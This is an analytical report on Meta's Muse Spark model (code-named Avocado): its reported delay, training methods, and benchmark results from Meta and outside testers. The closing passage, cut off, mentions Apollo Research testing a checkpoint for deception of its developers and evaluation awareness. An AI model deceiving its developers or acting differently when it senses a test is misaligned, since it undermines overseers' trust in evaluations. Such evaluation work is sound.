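| Result | Ahead of the base models, competitive with the finished ones | Behind |

The two lists of skills do not overlap, so both accounts can be true. Avocado could have matched Gemini 3.0 on knowledge and still been worse at writing software.

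It is reasonable to assume that the March tests used a later version, but this is unproven. Meta had had seven weeks to work on the model by then, and the source who spoke to Reuters described its performance as current. TestingCatalog's *Meta tests Avocado 9B, Avocado Mango Agent, and more*, which came out after the Times's report, found several Avocado versions in an internal menu of Meta's AI app, including one called "Avocado Thinking 5.6". The name suggests a reasoning model that had already been revised several times.

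Together, the memo and the March report suggest that Meta had a respectable base model but had not yet turned it into an equally good finished one. This is an inference, since neither Fu nor the Times's sources are quoted as saying so. Bosworth's remarks in Davos support it, as does Techzine's account, which attributed the trouble to post-training. Williams came to a similar view after the release, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI excel at post-training and that he did not think Meta's new team was "there yet". But he was judging the finished product from outside, so his view does not show what delayed the model in March.

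Some evidence also counts against the inference. CNBC's sources said in early December that Avocado was "wrestling with" performance tests related to training. Pretraining was still under way, so at least some of the difficulty came before the main post-training work. Their description is vague, however, and developers often give an unfinished base model a short trial of post-training to check its progress.

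The Financial Times's account suggests that the problem may not have been confined to post-training. Several people told the newspaper that the lab's research had run into difficulties, including with an attempt to write an entirely new codebase for training models. Meta ended up building Muse Spark partly with code and datasets associated with Llama 4. If the new training software was not ready in time, the base model may have been weaker than the lab had intended, even though it was Meta's best so far.

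Poor results in reasoning and coding can also start in pretraining. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the model has to succeed occasionally to learn. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 64 attempts, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer. For a model that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, the chance is only about 6 percent, so it will learn nothing from most problems of that difficulty. Engineers would first notice this as slow progress in post-training, although the cause might be that the base model had seen too little good code.

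Post-training was almost certainly unfinished in January, since both Fu and Bosworth indicated as much. This was probably the main reason Avocado trailed in March, though that is less certain. The April release makes this explanation somewhat more likely, because Meta could hardly have repeated the pretraining of a large model in four weeks.

### Whether Meta confirmed or denied the delay

Before the Times's report, Meta had not publicly named March or any other month for the release. Zuckerberg's "coming months" could have meant April or May as well as March, and in February both Wallstreetcn and Upadhyay noted that Meta had disclosed no timeline. The March date came from insiders. The only schedule that reporters attributed to a named Meta executive was the first half of 2026, which Wang gave to staff.

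Meta could therefore truthfully say that it had never missed an announced date, as had been true of Behemoth. The reported move from March to May was still a delay, even if Meta had shared the original plan only internally.

In the March statement, Meta's spokesperson did not say that the Times was wrong about the date, the test results or the talks on licensing Gemini. Earlier that week, on 9 March, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone had bluntly denied reports that Zuckerberg had sidelined Wang, responding "Totally false" on X, as reported by Gairola (2026) in *Meta Shuts Down Rumors Mark Zuckerberg Sidelined Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang*. Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Hiring Spree Doesn't Seem to Be Going So Great* carried both that denial and the milder statement on Avocado.

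The contrast is some evidence of a delay, but Stone could reject a rumour about Wang's position without committing Meta to anything. If a spokesperson had denied the move to May, reporters would have asked whether the model was coming in March, and Meta would have had to announce a date or look evasive. US securities law forbids listed companies to mislead investors about important matters, but it does not generally require them to answer rumours. A company has reason to be vague whether its product is late or its schedule is undecided.

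An evasive answer from Meta is useful evidence that the Times's report was accurate, but much weaker than the additional source Reuters found. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose that Meta sidesteps 90 percent of accurate reports about its products and 40 percent of inaccurate ones. A reader who had thought the report equally likely to be true or false should then raise its probability to about 69 percent.

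Meta's outright assurances also need careful reading. In July 2025 CNBC reported that leaders of the new division favoured closed models, and a spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was "unchanged". Nine months later Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. The spokesperson may have been right about the policy in July, but anyone who took the answer as a forecast would have been misled. The December statement about timing has the same limitation, because Meta could still change its plans in the new year even if it had changed nothing by 9 December.

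At the start of the January call, Kenneth Dorell, Meta's director of investor relations, told investors that results might differ from the company's forecasts and that Meta undertook "no obligation to update" them. Meta's silence about the schedule between January and March is therefore not evidence that the schedule had held.

TestingCatalog found signs in Meta's AI interface that the company was still sending some requests to Google's models. This makes the reported Gemini talks a little more believable, since Meta's engineers evidently had Gemini connected to their software. It does not show that Meta had agreed to use Gemini in its products, because developers routinely connect rivals' models for comparison.

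The spokesperson's only claim about the model's quality was that it would be "good". That is consistent with the assessment of the insiders, who had placed Avocado between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0.

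## What Meta released in April and how it tested it

On 8 April 2026, Meta released a new language model, Muse Spark, in its Meta AI app and on meta.ai. It published a general post and a technical post about the model that day, and neither contains the word "Avocado".

### The evidence that Muse Spark is Avocado

Axios, which had spoken to a Meta executive, reported that Muse Spark's code name was Avocado. Vanian (2026) wrote in CNBC's *Meta debuts new AI model, attempting to catch Google, OpenAI* that the model was "originally codenamed Avocado".

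Meta's leaders later came close to confirming that Avocado was Muse Spark's code name. In November, 凤凰网's *Meta告别AI模型水果代号* (2026) (roughly, "Meta says goodbye to fruit code names") summarised a Business Insider story that Meta would stop naming unfinished models after fruit. The article lists Avocado as Muse Spark's code name and reports that Zuckerberg and Wang confirmed some of the fruit names on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, but it doesn't specify which ones.

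Fu wrote in the January memo that Avocado offered a tenfold saving in compute over Llama 4 Maverick, and Meta made almost the same claim for Muse Spark in its April post. Nobody seems to dispute that Avocado and Muse Spark are the same project.

The insiders in March may not have been describing the same model that Meta released. TestingCatalog had found several Avocado versions in Meta's software that month, and Meta called Muse Spark "small and fast by design", with larger models still in development. The internal tests may have involved a version of a different size, or one with less training.

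### Why the model came out before May

Meta released Avocado more than three weeks before May, the earliest month the Times's sources had expected. If the original target was mid-March, as The Decoder reported, the model was a little over three weeks late, whereas a May release would have made it at least six weeks late.

Meta may have changed its schedule again. It had reason to hurry, because a model that trails its rivals looks worse after each of their releases. Axios noted that Anthropic had presented its Mythos model that same week and that OpenAI was finishing one code-named Spud. Post-training can also improve a model a lot in a month. But Meta had to complete its safety evaluations and prepare its apps before the launch, so it would have had to change its plan soon after the Times's report.

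The people who spoke to the Times and Reuters may also have been wrong about the new date. They may have known a cautious planning date, or one that managers had already revised. But they were right that Meta would not release the model in March.

The third possibility is that the sources meant a wider launch than the one in April. Muse Spark ran only in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, and some new features were available only in the United States. Meta offered the API only to selected partners, as a private preview. Kahn pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

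On 12 May Meta announced that Muse Spark was starting to power its assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, and would reach the company's smart glasses in the US and Canada over the next few weeks. Contemplating mode, the model's most powerful setting, came later. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which ends with the decision to release that mode in Meta AI, is dated 3 June. The wider rollout therefore took place in May and June, the months Reuters's source had named.

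That match suggests the sources may have been right, but only in hindsight. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that they meant WhatsApp or smart glasses rather than the model's first release. Most likely, Meta kept roughly to its May plan for the large apps and brought forward a smaller release that it could manage sooner. No public evidence shows when it made that decision.

Releasing the model through a chat app also suited its abilities. People who use a free assistant mostly ask short questions, and few ask it to repair a large program, which developers with API access would have tried on the first day.

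### Pretraining with a tenth of the compute

Meta's technical post describes three ways to use compute to improve a model: pretraining, reinforcement learning and more reasoning when the model answers. The post's best-known claim is about pretraining.

Engineers cannot afford to train a full-size model every time they want to test an idea, so they experiment on small ones. They train a series of small models with the new method, giving each more compute than the last, and record how well each performs. They then fit a curve to the results, known as a scaling law. A common form is

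L(C) = L₀ + a·C⁻ᵇ

where L is the model's error in predicting text it has not seen, C is the training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and *a* and *b* are constants from the fit. Rearranging the formula gives the compute needed to reach any chosen level of error L₁:

C₁ = (a / (L₁ − L₀))^(1/b)

The last step is to choose the level an older model reached and compare C₁ with the compute the older model needed. Meta made this comparison with Llama 4 Maverick and found that its new method reached the same capabilities "with over an order of magnitude less compute". It attributed the reduction to changes in the model's architecture, optimisation procedure and data selection. The post does not give the formula Meta fitted.

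According to The Decoder, Fu also wrote in the memo that Avocado was a hundred times more efficient than Behemoth. Meta left this figure out of its April post.

A standard approximation shows what these savings amount to:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

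Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which includes Meta's technical data for the Llama 4 models, lists about 22 trillion training tokens for Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta's 2025 announcement, gives no separate token count for Behemoth, so the calculation below uses the 30 trillion tokens of the overall Llama 4 data mixture.

| | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 288 billion |
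| Training tokens | 22 trillion | 30 trillion (assumed) |
| Estimated training compute | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
| Saving Meta reported | 10 times | 100 times |
| Compute to reach the same level with the new method | 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs | 5.2 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Time on Behemoth's 32,000 processors, old method | 2 days | 48 days |
| Time on the same processors, new method | 5 hours | 12 hours |

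Microsoft's page lists Maverick's training time as 2.38 million processor-hours. Combined with the Maverick estimate, that implies about 260 trillion operations per second for each processor. Meta reached 390 trillion when it trained Behemoth using a faster number format, so the estimate is at least about the right size.

By the table's estimate, Behemoth took 23 times as much compute as Maverick, yet the new method would need only a little over twice as much compute to match Behemoth as to match Maverick. If both of Meta's ratios are roughly right, Behemoth was not much better than Maverick as a base model, given how much more compute it took. That fits the doubts that people inside Meta reportedly had about Behemoth in 2025.

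The comparison slightly understates the new method's saving, because Maverick learned partly from Behemoth during pretraining and the formula leaves out the teacher's compute. But the same omission could make Avocado look more efficient than it was. Bloomberg's sources had said in December that TBD Lab was distilling from Google's, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models. If the small test models learned from such teachers, part of the saving was compute that other companies had paid for. Microsoft AI (2026), which says it designed its MAI-Thinking-1 model to avoid this kind of imitation, concedes that distillation is a faster way to acquire abilities. Meta has not said how much distillation it used to train Muse Spark.

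### Why the saving does not show how good the model is

Meta could have used a tenfold saving in compute to train a model as good as Maverick with less compute, or a better model with the same amount. With a tenth of Maverick's compute, Muse Spark would only have matched Maverick, which disappointed people in 2025. With as much compute as Maverick, it would have been as good as a model trained by the old method with ten times that amount. Either version would have been ten times as efficient as Maverick, but only the second would have had a chance against Gemini 3.0.

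Meta has not said which of these is closer to what it did. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture and training data among the details Meta did not disclose. Without the number of active parameters and training tokens, nobody outside the company can do the calculation for Muse Spark that is easy to do for Maverick. Meta's description of the model as small suggests that it used much of the gain to lower costs and speed up answers.

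Maverick is also a weak baseline. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic applies the same kind of scaling law to its own models. The paper puts Muse Spark at 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Magic had no access to Muse Spark's base model, so it presumably took this number from Meta's chart. If the two ratios are comparable, Kimi K2 was already about three times as efficient as Maverick, and a large part of Meta's tenfold improvement was catching up.

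Meta also wrote that Muse Spark was significantly more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". Like the comparison in Fu's memo, this one leaves out Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have found the same improvements earlier.

Meta fitted the scaling law to small base models. Such laws often hold for larger models too, but they don't cover post-training, which is the more likely cause of the weaknesses reported in March. Meta could therefore have used much less compute for pretraining even if everything the insiders said is true.

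### Reinforcement learning and the cost of thinking

Meta tracked Muse Spark's reinforcement learning using pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@16 scores. Suppose one model has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem in a set, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but the first has a pass@16 of almost 100 percent, while the second remains at 50 percent. Only the first can learn much from further training, because it solves every problem some of the time.

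Reinforcement learning can push a model towards the second condition. It rewards whatever works, so the model may settle on one approach and stop trying others. Pass@1 then rises while pass@16 stays flat or falls. Meta reported that both measures rose for Muse Spark, and concluded that training had made the model more reliable "without compromising reasoning diversity".

Both rose log-linearly, meaning that the score increased by the same amount each time the number of training steps grew by the same factor. For example, the improvement between steps 100 and 1,000 would take another 9,000 steps to repeat. Planners can use this pattern to estimate what a longer run will achieve, but it cannot continue indefinitely because no score can exceed 100 percent.

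Meta measured pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems. To check that the model had not merely adapted to those problems, Meta also tracked accuracy on tasks Muse Spark had not seen in training, and accuracy rose smoothly there too. This is decent evidence that Meta's reinforcement learning worked, which Meta had reportedly struggled to achieve with Behemoth. But the result is not unique to Meta, since Microsoft AI reported log-linear gains over many thousands of steps for MAI-Thinking-1 two months later. Smooth gains also don't show how Muse Spark compares with other models, because they only measure its improvement from its own starting point.

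Reasoning models have a further problem, which is that long reasoning costs money and makes users wait. For a company that wants to serve billions of people free of charge, this is serious. Meta therefore trained Muse Spark to be correct while charging it for the length of its reasoning. In its simplest form, the objective is to maximise the average of

R = correctness − λ × thinking time

Here correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, thinking time is the number of reasoning tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. Meta describes the objective in words and does not publish its exact form or the value of λ. If the penalty were 0.01 per thousand tokens, using another 10,000 tokens would subtract 0.1, so they would be worth using only if they raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

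On some tests, including the American mathematics competition AIME, Meta saw the model go through three stages. It first improved by reasoning for longer. Then the penalty began to dominate, and the model shortened its reasoning and solved problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". Finally, it lengthened its reasoning again and became even more accurate.

There is a plausible reason for this order. Early in training, extra steps turn many wrong answers into right ones, so longer reasoning earns a higher reward. Once the model can solve most of the problems, extra steps add little and shorter reasoning earns more. After the model learns to accomplish more with each token, using more tokens helps it solve the problems that remain. Meta reported the pattern only for a subset of its tests, so it may not be typical of other tasks, such as coding.

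### Contemplating mode

Contemplating mode is another way for a model to reason more. It uses several agents at once, each a separate run of the same model. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes a series of rounds in which the agents generate solutions and repeatedly refine them. The system then combines the results into one final answer, and only that answer is scored.

Running agents in parallel shortens the wait. If 16 agents each reason for a minute, the user waits about a minute for that round, although Meta uses 16 minutes of computing. A single agent would take about 16 minutes to do the same amount of reasoning. Combining the answers is the difficult part. A problem counts as solved under pass@16 if any of 16 attempts succeeds, but Contemplating mode has to pick out the right answer without knowing the solution.

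The mode's effect depends on the task. In the tests of laboratory knowledge in Meta's June report, the mode raised Muse Spark's score from 87.3 to 93.7 percent on questions about experimental protocols and from 49.7 to 51.9 percent on virology. On a molecular biology test, the score fell from 54.4 to 52.0 percent.

### Meta's benchmark results

Meta compared Muse Spark with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.2, all at their highest reasoning settings. It compared Contemplating mode with the slower and more expensive versions, Gemini 3.1 Deep Think and GPT-5.4 Pro. Kahn, *Life After Llama* and a developer guide by Lushbinary reported the main results.

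| Benchmark | Task | Muse Spark | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard expert questions | 58% (Contemplating) | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | The same questions | 50.2% (Contemplating) | Gemini Deep Think 48.4%, GPT-5.4 Pro 43.9% |
| FrontierScience Research | Scientific research problems | 38.3% (Contemplating) | GPT-5.4 Pro 36.7%, Gemini Deep Think 23.3% |
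| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health questions | 42.8% | GPT-5.4 40.1% |
| DeepSearchQA | Web research with lists as answers | 74.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 73.7% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Questions about charts | 86.4% | GPT-5.4 82.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 89.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3%, GPT-5.4 92.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 92.7% |

The 58 percent score on Humanity's Last Exam, which Meta featured in its technical post, needs the most care to interpret. The model could use a web browser and run commands on a computer. Meta blocked four websites where the answers might be posted, but answers can appear elsewhere. The score without tools is nearly eight points lower and is the one to compare with the rivals' scores in the table. With 2,500 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50 percent by about one point, so it could explain the lead over Gemini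 Deep Think but not the larger lead over GPT-5.4 Pro.

Most people could not use Contemplating mode, which earned these scores, in April. Meta had said it would release the mode gradually. *Life After Llama* reports that the ordinary Thinking mode did much worse, scoring 39.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam when Artificial Analysis tested it. After Maverick's 1417 points, readers had reason to check for differences between the model Meta tested and the one people could use. Meta handled the difference better this time because it named the mode, described the procedure and eventually released the mode.

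On FrontierScience Research, Meta averaged eight attempts per problem for its own model but gave Gemini Deep Think only one, through Google's website. A single attempt makes Gemini's result noisier but not lower on average, and noise is unlikely to explain the 15-point lead of Meta's model. Meta's model leads GPT-5.4 Pro by only 1.6 points.

The health result is more convincing. Meta had worked with over 1,000 physicians to prepare training data, so a strength in this area is expected. It also used a test and marking program that OpenAI had published, with an OpenAI model as the judge, which left Meta little room to favour itself. The CharXiv lead, on 1,000 questions, is probably real too. DeepSearchQA is closer to a tie. For agent tasks like this one, Meta ran rival models with its own software and warned that they might do better with tools tailored to them, which could easily erase the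 1.1-point lead.

Outside coding and agent tasks, Meta used the higher of a rival's published score and the score Meta obtained itself, which favored its competitors. For two benchmarks, it took the results from Artificial Analysis's leaderboards. Meta also disclosed that it had repaired faulty tests for five problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and for one in Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Each repair could raise a score slightly.

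Meta still chose which benchmarks to report, and a company can pick tests that suit its model without misstating a single number.

### The gaps Meta admitted

A Meta executive told Axios that Muse Spark did not set a new state of the art but was competitive at certain tasks, such as understanding images and health information. In its technical post, Meta reported "current performance gaps" in coding workflows and in long-horizon agentic systems, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

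Meta's June safety report shows how large such a gap could be. On Cybench, a set of 40 multi-step computer security challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent, against 93.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used only 37 of the challenges, but leaving out the other three would raise Muse Spark's score to at most about 71 percent. On CyberGym, which involves weaknesses in real software, Muse Spark scored 43.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent. Security is a specialized field, but these tasks require much of what ordinary programming agents do.

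In March, the Times's sources had named reasoning, coding and writing as weaknesses. Meta's admission is strong evidence that they were right about coding, since a company has nothing to gain by inventing a weakness at its own launch. Four more weeks of work had not closed that gap. The sources did not list long agentic tasks in March, though they may have counted them as coding.

The April results on reasoning were mixed. Muse Spark trailed all three main rivals on GPQA Diamond by three to five points, and it matched or beat their strongest versions only when many agents worked together. Someone who saw single-agent results in early March could fairly have said the model was behind. Meta listed reasoning among its competitive areas in April, so it either judged the remaining gap small or had improved the model since March.

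Meta's methodology document covers reasoning, images, coding, tool use and health, but it includes no test of writing. Meta therefore neither confirmed nor contradicted what the insiders had said about the model's writing.

Meta's figures also aren't a direct test of the ranking between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0, because Meta compared Muse Spark with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's current model by April. A model could lose to Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding and still have overtaken Gemini 3.0 since March.

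## How outside testers rated the released model

On the day Meta released Muse Spark, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher. The Times's sources had said in March that Avocado trailed the leading models from those three companies, and by this measure it still did. But it scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, Google's main 3.0-generation model, which the same sources had ranked above it.

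### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks in its index as models master the older ones. It used version 4.0 from January to June 2026. That version has ten benchmarks in four categories, each worth a quarter of the score.

DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the tests. Design for Online's *Muse Spark* reproduces many of the detailed results for Meta's model, and the AA-Omniscience figure below comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).

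| Category | Benchmark | Task | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce documents, slides and spreadsheets like those professionals make | Rating of 1,427 |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Solve a simulated customer's phone problem | 91.5% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Carry out difficult jobs at a computer's command line | 45.5% |
| Coding | SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 51.5% |
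| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without guessing | 4, on a scale from −100 to 100 |
| General | AA-LCR | Reason about long documents | 69.7% |
| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 75.9% |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert questions | 39.9% |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer doctoral-level science questions | 88.4% |
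| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve unpublished research problems in physics | 11% |

Terminal-Bench Hard comes closest to the work of a programming agent. Its 44 tasks include modernising an old COBOL program and recovering a lost password. The model gets up to 100 rounds to inspect the machine's state and plan its next commands. It gets credit for a task only if the result passes every automatic check, and Artificial Analysis averages three runs of each task.

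GDPval-AA scores models through blind comparisons on tasks from 44 occupations, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Two models do the same task, a third picks the better result without an answer key, and Artificial Analysis converts the outcomes into chess-style ratings like Chatbot Arena's. The judge in version 4.0 was one of Google's Gemini models. A judge may favor work that resembles its own, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 1,320 was lower than Muse Spark's, so any such bias did not put Google ahead.

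Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Index, on which Design for Online lists Muse Spark at 47.5. The model scored 45.5 on Terminal-Bench Hard and 51.5 on SciCode, so the index appears to give Terminal-Bench Hard twice the weight of SciCode ((2 × 45.5 + 51.5) / 3 = 47.5).

The Intelligence Index has no specific test of writing, one of the weaknesses the insiders reported, although the judge in GDPval-AA presumably gives some weight to how well a document reads. The index is also in English and mostly text, so it leaves out one of the model's strengths, understanding images. Muse Spark scored 80.5 percent on the image benchmark MMMU-Pro, second among the models Artificial Analysis had tested, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82.4 percent.

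The outside results support Meta's published figures. Meta reported 89.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, about one point more than Artificial Analysis measured. But Meta supplied the model for testing through early access, and without a public API testers had no good way to check that it matched the version in the app.

### The April scores

| Model | Intelligence Index 4.0 | Coding Index | Humanity's Last Exam | Tokens used for the index |
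|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 56 | 44.7% | 57 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 57 | 41.6% | 120 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | – | – | 157 million |
| Muse Spark | 52 | 47 | 39.9% | 58 million |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 48 | – | 37% | 56 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 32 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18 | – | – | – |

The index and coding scores of the leading models come from *Life After Llama*. Design for Online lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 34.6 points overall and 31.9 for coding, also taken from Artificial Analysis. Google updated that model during 2025, and Dataconomy's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Mar’ 25)* lists the first preview at 30 points.

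Maverick scored 18 points, down from 49 in April 2025, because the earlier score came from an older and easier version of the index. Muse Spark's 34-point lead over Maverick is measured on the same scale, but it partly reflects a change in the type of model. Muse Spark reasons before it answers, which Maverick did not do, and this helps on most of these tests.

A one-point difference, such as the one between Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6, means very little. In January, DeepLearning.AI reported GPT-5.2's score on version 4.0 as 51, while The Decoder reported it as 50. The four-point difference between Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro is more likely to be real.

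Muse Spark used about a third as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 and half as many as GPT-5.4. Meta had penalized long reasoning during training, so lower token use would be expected. Gemini 3.1 Pro used almost exactly the same number of tokens as Muse Spark and scored five points higher, so short reasoning does not fully explain Muse Spark's lower score.

### Testing the insiders' ranking

On this scale, the insiders' ranking would put Avocado between 35 and 48 points in March. At the top of that range, it would have needed only a small improvement to pass Gemini 3 Pro. The released model led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 17 points overall and about 15 in coding, so the insiders' claim that Avocado beat that model was true by April.

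Muse Spark beat Gemini 3 Pro on the composite score and on several individual tests. It led by about three points on Humanity's Last Exam and two on CritPt. Its lead on GDPval-AA was larger. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,316, more than 100 points above Gemini 3 Pro, which therefore scored below about 1,216. Given the gap between Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro, the judge should prefer Muse Spark's work at least three times out of four. Gemini 3 Pro did better on AA-Omniscience, with 13 points to Muse Spark's 4.

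Coding is harder to compare. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro had the best SciCode result of any model it had tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro then raised Google's scores to 59 percent on SciCode and 54 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, and Artificial Analysis counted coding among its biggest gains over the older model. Gemini 3 Pro's Coding Index was therefore below 56, and could have been above or below Muse Spark's 47. The insiders may still have been right about coding in April, even if Muse Spark is compared with the older Gemini.

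Further post-training may be one reason the model scored higher in April than the March account suggested. Meta later took three months to gain eight points on a revised version of the index, so a jump from the middle of the insiders' range to 52 in four weeks would have been unusually fast. But a gain of five or six points seems possible, especially if the test results the insiders saw were already some weeks old.

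Meta's internal tests may also have measured different skills from the Intelligence Index. Much of the index covers skills other than reasoning, coding and writing, such as helping a telephone customer, following instructions and finding information in long documents. A model could trail Gemini 3 Pro in all three of the reported areas and still have a higher average score on the index.

A composite score can also hide a weak area. Muse Spark's Coding Index was ten points below GPT-5.4's, but coding counts for only a quarter of the Intelligence Index, so the gap lowered Muse Spark's overall score by just 2.5 points. For a programmer choosing between the two models, the ten-point gap matters more. On Terminal-Bench Hard, Muse Spark trailed GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and even Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's cheaper model. It was 8.5 percentage points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, or a little less than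 four of the 44 tasks.

The most natural explanation is that the model improved somewhat in March, since Meta had postponed the release to work on it. But the coding results suggest that Muse Spark's average score overstates its ability at coding, which is what the insiders complained about. The April scores cannot show that the insiders were wrong in March, because nobody outside Meta tested the March version.

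Artificial Analysis has not tested writing. The nearest evidence comes from an exploratory experiment in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, in which four models held 250 anonymous group conversations and then ranked one another as conversation partners. Muse Spark came third, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other models praised its vivid metaphors but remarked that it tended to build on the others' ideas. Language models may be unreliable judges of style, and conversation is only one kind of writing, but the result does not suggest that Muse Spark wrote better than its main rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic.

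A model with Muse Spark's score would have ranked first in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 led the index with about 51 points. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* listed it at 57 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 53. Even a mid-March release at 52 points would have put Meta behind both Google and Anthropic.

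### Why the same model later scored 43 and 31

In July, Artificial Analysis listed the April version of Muse Spark at 43 points on its index. Its *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* later showed the same version at 31. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed the index, not because the model had become worse.

Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 16 June, replaced the telecom test and Terminal-Bench Hard with newer task sets. It also dropped IFBench, on which the best models had become hard to tell apart, and raised the weight of agent tasks from 25 to 34 percent. These changes removed two of Muse Spark's highest scores, 91.5 percent for telecom support and 75.9 percent for following instructions.

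| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 51 | −6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Muse Spark | 52 | 43 | −9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Muse Spark shrank from five points to three, while GPT-5.4's lead grew from five to eight. None of the three models had changed, so the size of Meta's shortfall depends on what the index includes. Muse Spark's Coding Index score moved in the opposite direction, rising from 47 to 59, although its SciCode result stayed at about 52 percent. The new terminal test allowed more rounds of work and no longer limited tokens, which may have helped.

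The figure of 31 is an estimate for version 4.3.2, from September and October. By then the index included several new tests, which Artificial Analysis could not run on the April model because it had no public API. Artificial Analysis had also removed GPQA Diamond, another test on which Muse Spark had scored close to 90 percent. Similar revisions had lowered scores before, and the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor in January, according to The Decoder.

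Muse Spark scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the version of the rating that covers both models. Muse Spark's 43 points and Gemini 3 Pro's 48 come from different versions, so they don't show that the insiders' ranking still held after the release.

### Other outside results

A second testing company, Vals AI, also ranked Muse Spark near the top. In Vals AI's *Muse Spark* (2026), the model entered the company's composite Vals Index in third place with 65.66 percent. Vals AI ran its tests through Meta's private API, so the doubt about which version testers received applies here too. The result is still useful because Vals AI used a different set of tests and reached nearly the same ranking as Artificial Analysis.

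Muse Spark's coding did better with human voters than on automatic tests. LMArena's *Muse Spark debuts at #7 in the Code Arena* (2026) announced on 22 April that the model had entered its coding leaderboard at seventh, which made Meta the third-ranked company. Meta ranks higher than its model because some rivals have several models on the list.

This leaderboard ranks models by human preference, like the one on which Maverick got its disputed score. Voters can easily judge whether a small program looks good and does what they asked, but they are less likely to notice a fault that appears only in unusual cases, which the checks in Terminal-Bench are designed to catch. Muse Spark could therefore be good at writing attractive short programs and still be weak at long repair jobs, which is close to what Meta said about the model.

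Security tests support the second part of that description. Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking skills, wrote in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it had run the model on CyScenarioBench, its collection of multi-stage attacks. Muse Spark scored zero on ten scenarios, according to Meta's safety report. GPT-5.4 had averaged 11 percent on an earlier version with eleven scenarios. Both scores are low, so the test mostly shows that Muse Spark could not carry out long operations of this kind.

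### Apollo Research and evaluation awareness

Meta also had Apollo Research, an outside company that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, test a checkpoint of the model from shortly before the launch. Apollo's alignment evaluations check whether a model acts as its developers intend, for example by placing it in an invented situation where it could gain by deceiving them.

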